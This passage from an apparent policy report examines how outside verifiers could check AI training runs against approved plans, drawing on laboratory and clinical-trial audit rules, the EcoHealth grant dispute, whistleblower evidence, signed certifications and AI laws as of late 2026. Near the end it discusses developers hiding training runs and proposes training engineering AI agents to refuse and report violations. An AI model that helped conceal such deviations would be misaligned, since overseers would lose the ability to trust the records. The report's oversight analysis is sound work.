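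Clinical trials have a further rule that would suit training runs. Researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval to change a trial's protocol, but they may act at once to remove an immediate hazard to participants and report the change afterwards. An AI plan could likewise let the developer stop a run or return to an earlier checkpoint without asking, if it told the reviewer within a day. Anthropic, for example, returned to an earlier checkpoint when it discarded three days of reinforcement learning. Adding new data or a new reward is rarely an emergency, so it should still wait for approval.

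Part 58 defines raw data as the original observations needed to reconstruct the study. The laboratory must archive them, generally for at least two or five years depending on what happens to the application. For a training run, the equivalent would include the token files, the log of the data order, the configuration files, the checkpoints and the rollouts with their scores. It would also include the logged loss values, but not a chart of them in the developer's final report.

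The company's submission to the FDA must state that each study followed the rules, or explain why it didn't. The EPA's parallel rules for pesticide studies, listed in the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance*, call this a "statement of compliance or non-compliance". That name is sensible, because a form that only allowed a statement of compliance would give an honest developer no proper place to record what went wrong.

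IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 58* (2025), a guide for companies, explains that Good Laboratory Practice rules govern how laboratories collect and keep data but don't guarantee that the science is valid. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry-funded testing, makes the same criticism and points to a second fraud, at Craven Labs in the 1990s. That fraud came more than a decade after the FDA's rules took effect, so signatures and internal inspectors did not prevent all fraud. The first version of the rules also required too much, and the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987) substantially reduced the paperwork and changed the provisions on quality assurance and protocols.

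### How clinical trials protect their records

Trials on people raise a different difficulty because the data come from many hospitals, and the sponsor sees most of the data only as database entries. Inspectors judge these entries by five criteria, known as ALCOA. The table shows how the criteria apply to a blood-pressure reading and to a change in a training run's learning rate.

| Criterion | Blood-pressure reading | Change of learning rate |
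|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record names who took it | The log names the engineer or program that made the change |
| Legible | Someone can read it years later | The file still opens, and its fields have clear meanings |
| Contemporaneous | The nurse wrote it down at the time | The system logged it as it took effect |
| Original | It is the first record or a certified copy | It is the system's own log, not a summary written for the verifier |
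| Accurate | It matches what the instrument showed | It matches the value the optimizer used |

For electronic records, Part 11 of the same FDA regulations also requires the system to keep an audit trail, a secure record with computer-generated times of who created, changed or deleted an entry. A change may not hide the earlier value, and the company must keep the trail for as long as the record itself.

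AI developers already have something like an audit trail in version-control software, which records changes to code. But engineers with the right permissions can rewrite its history, and it may not cover settings that somebody changes by hand during a run. Anthropic's contractor platforms were worse, because the setting that turned off the safety filters also stopped the logging. The audit trail for a training run should sit on a system that the training team can't edit, and the developer should lodge its hash every day.

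An audit trail can't show that the first entry was true. Trial monitors therefore visit hospitals and compare entries in the sponsor's database with the source, such as a patient's medical file. Checking every entry is slow and expensive. In January 2025, the drug regulators' harmonisation council completed the current international guideline, ICH E6(R3), under which sponsors should match the amount of checking to the risk, concentrating on the data that matter most to participants' safety and the reliability of the results. Sponsors may combine visits with central checks of the whole database.

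The same principle supports repeating all of a model's declared fine-tuning but only a small sample of its pretraining.

Central checks can also reveal invented data. If a hospital reports 200 blood-pressure readings from an instrument that shows whole numbers, about 20 should end in each digit. If 45 end in 7, chance is a very poor explanation, because fewer than 1 in 10,000 honest hospitals would have so many readings ending in any one digit. Staff who round to the nearest 10 would also produce too many zeros without inventing anything, so analysts compare each hospital with the others in the trial before sending an inspector.

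This method probably won't work well for frontier training runs, because a trial may have a hundred hospitals measuring the same thing, while a frontier run has few close equivalents. The statistical tests that Nguyen and colleagues tried on training logs did barely better than guessing.

### How often finished trials depart from their plans

Most countries and leading journals expect researchers to say in advance which outcomes a trial will measure. Otherwise, researchers could measure twenty things and publish only the three that came out well. *COMPare*, a project at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, tested how well this rule works when journals have promised to follow it but nobody reliably enforces it.

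The team checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, it found the protocol or registry entry from before the trial started and looked for every planned outcome in the published paper. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows changes to outcomes if the paper declares and explains them. The team counted a declared change as correct.

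| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | 76% of 97 |
| Planned secondary outcomes reported | 55% of 818 |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| New outcomes that the paper declared as new | 13.7% |
| Trials with at least one discrepancy that needed correcting | 58 of 67 (87%) |

Many of these discrepancies may be harmless, and the count doesn't show that anyone meant to mislead. But in an earlier review, switched outcomes favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials where researchers could tell. The 87% was measured in a field with public plans, a written standard and educated readers, and it suggests that a reviewer who approves a training plan and never compares it with the run should expect undeclared changes. It is not an estimate of the rate in AI training, because developers and medical researchers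 have different reasons to change their plans.

The team sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of them, with a median delay of 99 days. Two journals rejected every letter they received. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that the project treated any change after the start as bad science, and the team replied that researchers only had to declare the changes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote, in correspondence published by the Centre for Evidence Based Medicine, that any interested reader could compare the article with the registration and protocol. That comparison took the team between one and seven hours per trial, and only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial started.

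For one trial, the team found that two registry entries and a protocol from the same period each listed different planned outcomes. A developer could create the same confusion by giving the reviewer one plan and its engineers another. The plan needs a single authoritative version, with every amendment attached.

### A limit on virus growth

Pathogen research is a closer parallel to a training plan with a hard limit. In 2014 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, to study how bat coronaviruses might infect people. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Later that year the US government paused funding for experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous, and in 2016 the NIH institute in charge of the grant asked whether the planned hybrid viruses fell under the pause.

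EcoHealth thought it highly unlikely that the hybrids could cause disease, but it offered to stop and report if they grew faster than set benchmarks. The institute concluded that the pause did not apply, but it made the offer a condition of the grant. According to the US health department's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), if a hybrid's growth exceeded its parent strain's by more than "1 log" (tenfold), EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with it and send in the data.

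The condition had a number, a comparison and a required action, which is more than many promises about AI training have. It did not specify which cells or animals to measure the growth in, how long after infection to measure it, or how many hours EcoHealth had to report it. According to HHS, the agency accidentally left the condition out of the 2017 award. The 2018 version compared growth with wild strains instead of the parent strain, and it required EcoHealth to notify the agency immediately but no longer explicitly required it to stop. Anyone checking an experiment would first have to work out which version was in force when it was run.

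EcoHealth's report on the grant's fifth year, which ended in May 2019, was due at the end of September 2019, but EcoHealth didn't file it until August 3, 2021. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) faults both NIH and EcoHealth for the delay. HHS policy required NIH to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but the auditors found no evidence that NIH had asked for this one until July 2021.

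When NIH finally read the report, it concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had probably exceeded the limit. EcoHealth disputed this, saying it had described the same experiment in the previous year's report. NIH's experts thought the two experiments were more likely than not different. The original laboratory notebooks could have settled the question, and NIH asked for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022. EcoHealth had no copies and forwarded the requests to Wuhan, but NIH never received the notebooks.

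The auditors did not judge the science. They agreed with NIH that an annual report is not immediate notification, but found no evidence that NIH had ever explained what "immediate" meant. NIH told them it did not believe either experiment was connected to the virus that causes COVID-19.

EcoHealth kept in touch with its partner in Wuhan, and the auditors counted at least 20 in-person meetings with staff there between 2014 and 2019. They also found that EcoHealth's agreements with partners allowed it to examine their records, although NIH later said that the Wuhan agreement lacked a required clause on access. Either way, a right to see the notebooks was of little use once Wuhan stopped cooperating. If EcoHealth had collected copies of the notebooks each month, it would already have had most of the evidence.

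NIH's system logs did settle one dispute. EcoHealth said it had tried to file the report in July 2019 but NIH's online system had locked it out. NIH examined the logs and found that the lead researcher had started the report that month but had not sent it to the official who had to sign it. EcoHealth had used the system on 72 days over the following two years. The logs did show a locked password in July 2021, but the researcher kept getting in by another route. In an October 2021 email, EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, gave another explanation, that after the grant's renewal "we assumed we didn't need to" file. The logs were convincing because NIH kept them and EcoHealth could not edit them.

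In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

Even if the report had been on time, NIH would have learned of a June 2018 experiment in September 2019, about 16 months later, which is too late for a duty to stop to be useful. In practice the condition depended on the people doing the experiment to notice the result and report themselves. A training plan that required the developer to stop at 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of reinforcement learning and report once a year would have the same problem, because this stage takes less than nine days in the example plan. The limit would work only if the verifier received the running total at least daily, from a log that the training team could not change.

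### US policy in December 2026

The rules for such research have since become stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House science office approved on July 20, replaces a 2024 policy and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This covers work that could have serious consequences for society and that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment.

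Research that might lead to such a result can still get funding if an independent body reviews it first. The researcher must then follow an approved plan for limiting the risk. A committee at the researcher's institution checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan, and the funding agency must approve any changes to it. If the work may have produced such a result, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

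The 24-hour deadline fixes one defect of the EcoHealth condition but not the other, since the policy still relies on researchers to recognise a forbidden result, with a yearly check behind them. The policy also lets the review body audit a random sample of up to 25% each year of the declarations in which researchers say their work isn't covered. Even at the maximum rate, about three in four false declarations would go unaudited.

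Much of this is not yet in effect. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, and funding for potentially dangerous work remains suspended until the guidance and the review system exist. The ban does not cover privately funded research, and the policy says that stopping such research would take new legislation. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell what is allowed.

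NIH is separately rewriting its general biosafety rules. The current rules require institutions to report "significant problems" within 30 days and some exposures immediately, while the draft lists the types of incident to report, including any incident in the two highest-security classes of laboratory (NIH, 2026). A list leaves less room for argument about which incidents must be reported. An AI plan could similarly require the developer to report whenever it restarts from an earlier checkpoint, changes a reward or finds a document from an excluded source.

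### Where the comparison fails

A training run produces far too many records for a quality assurance unit to read. The trials in *COMPare* had about 14 planned outcomes each, whereas the example plan has about 2.5 million steps of pretraining, 59,000 steps of reinforcement learning and more than 300 hardware failures. Software would have to do most of the comparing, and people would check samples and whatever the software flagged.

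Training also moves faster than the procedures. A study of whether a drug causes cancer in rats takes about two years, which leaves time for inspections and signed amendments. In the example plan, the developer has the cluster for 60 days. A yearly check would be too slow for a change mid-run, and so would the pathogen policy's 90-day target for an independent review. The plan therefore has to specify in advance which changes the developer may make alone and how quickly the reviewer must decide on the rest.

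*COMPare* carried out its outside check without anyone's permission because registries and journals are open to readers. Outsiders could not check a frontier model's training run this way, because the plan contains trade secrets and parts of it could help someone build a dangerous system. The public could see the plan's date and hash, and perhaps a list of amendments by type, but only a verifier with access to the records could compare the plan with the run.

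AI developers also have no settled standard of practice. A drug-safety inspector can hold a laboratory to its own written procedures and draw on more than forty years of earlier inspections. Nobody has agreed which deviations in AI training are minor, what a complete log contains or how long to keep a checkpoint. Early reviewers of training runs will probably ask for some records that turn out to be useless, as the FDA did.

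AI training is easier to check in one respect, because a verifier can repeat a segment of pretraining in hours or days. Repeating a two-year animal study would take another two years and new animals, and the result would still differ somewhat, so drug regulators depend heavily on paperwork. Replay can't recover why a change was made, who approved it, or a branch that the developer deleted, so those are the records developers most need to keep as carefully as a laboratory does.

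## Staff reports and sworn statements

An engineer who takes part in a secret training run knows that it happened, why somebody wanted it and who agreed to hide it. Unedited logs may show that the run happened, but they rarely show the reason for it.

If the developer in the example plan hides the 26-minute fine-tuning run behind an invented crash, the engineer on call that night knows that no chip failed and can tell the verifier. Staff can also tell the verifier about chips in a building the developer never declared, or confirm that a suspicious change was an honest mistake.

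People who break rules at work often falsify records. According to ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026*, which covers 2,402 cases that fraud examiners investigated, 28% of the frauds involved fake electronic files and 28% involved altered ones. Only 11% involved no concealment.

### Visits and interviews

Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. National intelligence suits treaties between rival states. A domestic verifier would rely on whistleblower programmes and interviews.

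Their whistleblower programme assumes that the developer may be watching its employees. Encrypted messages don't protect somebody whose office or computer is under surveillance, so employees instead visit an office that the verifier controls:

1. The developer regularly sends the relevant staff, whether or not they have anything to report. Every visit lasts equally long, so a whistleblower doesn't stand out.
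2. Each employee reads the developer's declarations about their own work, on a screen that neither side's representative can see. The verifier uses a hash to confirm that the developer made the same declarations elsewhere.
3. The employee tells the verifier about anything that doesn't match. They may describe a violation but may not hand over weights, data or code.

Reading the declarations matters because an employee can know about a deviation without recognising it as one. A data engineer who has never seen the exclusion list might load a folder of virology papers in good faith.

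The developer could send impostors in place of the real staff. Baker and colleagues suggest checking each person's identity against publications and social media, and testing whether they know what someone in their job should know. An impostor could also report the deception.

Staff may unintentionally reveal a deviation in an interview, but the verifier shouldn't rely on how honest they seem. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined many experiments and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Asking for details that the verifier can check is better. For example, three engineers could separately explain what failed during the 26-minute crash, who repaired it and how the job restarted, and the verifier could compare their answers with the repair records.

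### The chance that somebody reports

If n people know about a deviation and each independently reports it with probability q, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>.

With 50 people and a 2% chance each, this gives 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. Nobody has measured q for AI staff, so the table shows a range.

| People who know | q = 0.5% | q = 2% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
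| 2 | 1% | 4% | 19% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% | 65% |
| 50 | 22% | 64% | 99% |
| 200 | 63% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3. But far fewer people may know about a particular deviation. Many people would probably notice a second large model that occupied the whole cluster for 11 days, while one or two engineers could carry out the 26-minute fine-tuning run. Staff reports are therefore least likely to reveal the same small deviations that compute accounting misses.

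Technical checks can make staff more likely to report a deviation from the plan, because more people have to help hide it. If the verifier also examines power readings and replays segments of the run, the developer needs people to alter the meter data and forge a training transcript.

The formula assumes that staff decide independently whether to report, which is doubtful because colleagues share managers, lawyers and rumours. Suppose staff at half of all companies trust the reporting channel and each have a 4% chance of using it, while staff at the other half would never use it. The average is still 2%, but the chance of a report about a deviation known to 50 people falls from 64% to 44%. Shared influences like this lower the chance of a report for any given average, because much of the extra willingness is in companies where somebody would probably have reported anyway.

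Differences between individuals have the opposite effect. If 49 people would never report and one certainly would, the average chance of reporting is again 2%, but there will be a report. A developer planning a concealment would try to keep that person out of it.

The two numbers in the formula also affect each other. Employees may stay silent because they expect a colleague to speak up. Texas McCombs' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which very large rewards reduce whistleblowing because companies respond by telling their employees less. If a reward doubled q from 2% to 4%, but the developer halved the number of people who knew from 50 to 25, the chance of a report would stay at 64%.

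### Who exposes fraud

ACFE found that tips exposed 43% of the frauds, almost three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Organisations with a hotline or other formal reporting channel typically found a fraud after 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. The organisations with a channel may also have been better run in other ways.

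Even at that speed, a report would probably arrive long after the example plan's 60 days were over. The verifier could follow it up only if the developer had kept the checkpoints and logs.

Most of these frauds also harmed the employer, so it had a reason to listen. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) offers a closer comparison. It covers 216 alleged frauds by large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC, the US financial markets regulator. The study could include only frauds that somebody discovered.

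In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Among those who gave their names, 82% said they had lost their job, been forced out or had their duties significantly changed. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress introduced in 2002 had any effect.

### Paying for information

Financial rewards seem to work better. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and usually receives 15–30% of the money recovered. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries, and the difference remained after accounting for other features of the industries.

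Two later studies support this. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash‐for‐Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that after court decisions increased the rewards, the number of lawsuits rose and a larger share ended in a settlement. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, estimate that the SEC's reward programme, in place since 2011, made accounting fraud 12–22% less likely at companies that state reward laws did not already cover.

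Rewards also attract weak claims. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2019), Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos found that only 30% of the False Claims Act lawsuits they studied led to a settlement. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people, and awarded more than $60 million to 48 people (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Baker and colleagues suggest paying rewards only when independent evidence confirms the allegation.

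An AI programme might have to pay far more per person, because AI researchers can have much more at stake. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers lose about $6,500 a year in income and can expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover 21 years of losses. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 when he was leaving the company and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

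### Signing for the run

Whistleblowing is voluntary, but a regulator can require a named officer to sign a statement. The best-known example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a US public company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They state that, based on their knowledge, the report contains no important falsehood or misleading omission. They also take responsibility for the controls that bring important information to them. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

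The federal false-statements law, section 1001 of the criminal code, is broader because it doesn't require an oath. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes an important false statement in a matter under the federal government's authority can face up to five years in prison. A certificate given only to a private auditor might fall outside this law, so the plan should require the developer to file it with a federal agency.

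Prosecutors still have to prove what the officer knew. At HealthSouth, a US hospital company, five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over a huge accounting fraud. The chief executive, Richard Scrushy, said his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Four years later, a judge found him responsible in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

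It is hard to tell whether certification changes conduct, because Sarbanes-Oxley introduced several other reforms at the same time. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Act companies manipulated their accounts less but more often changed real business decisions to improve reported profits, for example by cutting discretionary spending. An AI developer might similarly move forbidden work into an activity its certificate doesn't mention, such as buying synthetic data from another company, so the certificate has to cover everything that shaped the model.

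For the example plan, an officer could sign this:

> I am responsible for this training run. Annex A lists every training stage, dataset, reward source, teacher model and group of chips that we used to make the released model. Annex B lists every difference from the approved plan and its amendments. Nobody changed, deleted or invented a record that the plan requires us to keep. The heads of data, pretraining, post-training and cluster operations have signed the same statement for their own work.

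Small changes in wording can remove much of its value:

| Wording | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| "The list is complete" | Any missing item |
| "To my knowledge, the list is complete" | A missing item that the officer knew about |
| "The list is complete in all material respects" | A missing item that a court considers important |
| "After the enquiries in Annex C, I know of nothing missing" | A missing item that the officer knew about, or an enquiry that never took place |

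The qualifier "to my knowledge" would have mattered when Anthropic accidentally used the chain of thought in scoring. Before anyone noticed the error, an officer could truthfully have signed a statement that, to their knowledge, the scoring program received only approved inputs. Without the qualifier, the statement would have been false, though an honest mistake would not have been a crime under section 1001.

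The qualified wording also gives an officer a reason not to ask questions. If a company insists on it, the reviewer should at least require a list of the enquiries the officer made. Signatures from the head of each stage also help, because hiding a deviation might then require several people to lie in writing.

Civil penalties can apply without proof that the officer lied. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it limits fines to $1 million per violation.

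Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law with civil penalties that are based on a company's worldwide annual revenue and increase with repeated violations. If the penalty for a false certificate were 1% of revenue, a company with $5 billion in revenue would pay $50 million. A whistleblower who received 10–30% of that penalty would get $5–15 million, compared with at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine.

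### Legal protection in December 2026

A manager who refuses to sign a false certificate may need as much protection as an employee who reports one. SB 53 bars retaliation only against employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. A data engineer who found virology papers in the training files might not be protected. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company.

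Whether a whistleblower is protected also depends on what they report. SB 53 covers reports of violations of the law itself and of specific, substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risks. Sayidali and colleagues point out that other US whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Departing from an approved plan may not be illegal, so reports of it may be unprotected. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by requiring developers to follow the plan.

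The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill would protect people who report AI dangers to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, according to Legisletter's summary of the same name. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to a committee in May 2025.

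The EU's AI Office opened an online channel in November 2025 where people can anonymously report breaches of the AI Act. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has also barred retaliation against people who report such breaches, including employees, contractors and former staff. However, the channel and the protection would cover a deviation from an approved plan only if it also broke the AI Act, for example by making the public summary of training data false.

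Retaliation can be hard to prove even where it is illegal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other employees may decide reporting is too risky. A verifier could reduce this risk by recording the date of each report, so that an employee later dismissed can prove that the report came first.

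### Silence, false alarms and fewer witnesses

Confidentiality agreements can discourage people from reporting even if no court would enforce them. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, argues that restrictive agreements allegedly used by AI companies discourage current and former staff in this way. Before approving a plan, the reviewer could require the developer to tell everyone on the project, in writing, that they may speak to the verifier.

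Staff who are allowed to speak may still have nothing to report, because a developer can divide the work so that one team prepares a dataset, another starts the job, and neither sees the approved plan. Companies also restrict access to protect the weights from theft, so a verifier can't treat limited access as a sign of guilt. The verifier can interview people from neighbouring teams and look for work that no team can explain.

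Some reports will be mistaken or malicious. Suppose an honest developer has 1,000 employees, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of filing a false report. The chance of at least one false report is 63%. If a developer did deviate from its plan, and 50 people knew and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one true report would be almost the same, at 64%. A report is therefore weak evidence until the verifier has checked it.

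A useful report includes a detail the verifier can follow up, such as a date, a job number or the name of a dataset. Even an accurate account of a company's poor safety culture would not help a verifier choose which checkpoint to replay. Broader warnings can still influence lawmakers. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in calling for binding safety standards.

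The number of witnesses may also shrink as AI systems do more of the engineering. If each person who knew about a deviation had a 2% chance of reporting it, reducing their number from 50 to 10 would lower the chance of at least one report from 64% to 18%. Baker and colleagues expect some human witnesses to remain, including company leaders and data-centre staff. They also suggest requiring developers to train the AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but the people who removed it could then report the developer.

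Automation could also leave better evidence of intent. A manager can ask a colleague to hide a training run without leaving a record, but has to give an AI agent instructions that a computer can store. The approved plan could require the developer to keep those instructions and submit a hash of them every day, along with the hashes of its other logs.

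## Auditors, embedded evaluators and the legal right to see records

Almost all of the evidence described so far belongs to the developer or to companies it pays. A verifier needs a legal power, a contract or an invitation to see it, and a document to compare it with. No frontier AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the EU requires a developer to get a training plan approved and then requires someone to check the finished run against it. But some of these laws, and some proposals in the US Congress, would give outsiders part of what they need.

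| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | When it acts | Access to training records | What a checker could compare them with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mainly at release | None as a routine | Developer's own safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Mainly at release | None as a routine | Developer's own safety framework |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed; audits start in 2028 | Yearly | Through an outside auditor | Developer's own commitments |
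| EU AI Act | In force | When the Commission asks | Documents, further information, source code | Developer's technical documentation |
| White House accord | Agreement | Auditor due by December 31 | Depends on the auditor's contract | Developer's internal controls |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Bill | Yearly, or every six months for the largest developers | All records "reasonably necessary" | Developer's own safety framework |
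| MONITOR Act | Bill | Before release | Through independent verifiers | Conditions for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill | Before a model is used inside or outside the company | Through government evaluators on site | Government standards and possibly limits on inputs |
| Amodei's principles | Proposal | Before some training, and during development | Through embedded evaluators | Risk assessments and speed limits |

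### Laws already passed

SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the idea behind the law as one where companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies can check their claims. But the law gives nobody a routine right to read token files or scheduler logs. California's attorney general could demand such records in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, and outsiders would see few signs of a hidden fine-tuning run.

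New York's RAISE Act follows the same model. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Nobody approves a training plan under the Illinois law either, so auditors will have to compare a developer's conduct with the developer's own promises.

The European Commission has the broadest access of any regulator discussed here. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on the training process, the data and the computation, and hand it over on request. The Commission can also ask for any other information it needs to judge whether the developer has complied. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and their access can include the source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines since August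 2026.

In the example plan, the Commission could therefore ask for the job logs and the log of the data order if it needed them to check the documentation. It would still have trouble finding a deviation, because the developer writes the documentation and has to keep it up to date. A developer that had secretly decided to double its reinforcement learning could accurately document the larger figure, and only a plan lodged before the run would show that the figure had changed. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, so a developer might argue that the Commission has no authority over a model kept for internal use.

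### The White House accord and the December deadline

The September 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence calls for internal controls, internal checking, outside audits and oversight by the company's board. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

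The arrangement resembles the one in drug-safety laboratories, where an internal unit inspects the work and outsiders inspect the laboratory. An internal team could compare a training run with its plan every day, and the outside auditor could repeat a sample of the team's checks. But the accord is not a statute, so what the auditor can see depends largely on the contract. A contract that would work for the example plan might include this:

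The auditor may read the job logs, token files, data-order log, scoring code, rollouts and checkpoints of every run that contributed to a released model, including discarded branches. It may re-run any part of the training on machines it controls, and may keep hashes of everything it reads. The developer may not delete any of these records until the auditor has signed its report.

The last point is urgent because Prometheus, the monitoring program, deletes chip telemetry after 15 days by default. An auditor who started on December 31 might find none left from a run that ended in November.

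Critics also doubt that voluntary access is enough. In a letter to the Senate on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that the companies decide how much their voluntary transparency commitments cover, and asked Congress to require independent audits. A week earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had objected to the secrecy of another voluntary arrangement, for federal review of frontier systems. Because its terms are confidential, the public can't tell whether the government sees training records or only the finished model.

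### Three bills in Congress

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would get timely access to all materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the job. Its report would have to describe any material deviation from the framework and the reason for it.

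A developer that refused could pay up to $1 million for each day the refusal continued. After 47 days, the total could reach $47 million, which is what it would cost to rent the example plan's cluster for 60 days at $2 per chip-hour.

The auditor could probably obtain most of the records in the contract above if they were relevant to the framework. But the framework covers how the company manages catastrophic risk, and it doesn't have to mention the number of tokens or the sources of reward. A developer could close this gap by adding one sentence to its framework, promising to file a plan before each large training run and to follow it or get an amendment. The yearly audit would then have to cover deviations from the plan. Regulators could also require this sentence, since the bill lets them set minimum requirements for frameworks.

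Three details would weaken such an audit:

- **Records.** The audit clause makes the developer keep the audit report for as long as the model is in use and five years after, but sets no such period for checkpoints or logs. A yearly audit could begin ten months after a 60-day run had finished.
- **Size of the run.** The bill covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. The example plan uses less than a third of that, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fall below the line. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it. SB 53 uses the same number, while the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup>.
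- **Revenue.** A "large" developer must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million over three years. A company that spent billions on training and sold nothing would escape the audit, unless an affiliated company had the revenue.

Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of three bills, with no binding federal safety standards.

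Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Both checks would take place between the end of training and the model's first use or release. This would be a good time to compare the run with its plan, because most of the records still exist and the developer wants permission to go ahead. But as Hashim and colleagues describe them, the checks concern how dangerous the model is, so a model could pass even if its training run departed from the plan.

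The SAFE AI Act also contains the provision closest to an approved plan. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make a company set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models" and keep to them. Training computation is one such input, and CAISI would need the kind of compute accounting described earlier to enforce a limit on it.

The sponsors are still drafting the bill. They ask experts for comments on the outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs' office. They also promise civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues write that most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that time, the example cluster could complete nine 60-day runs.

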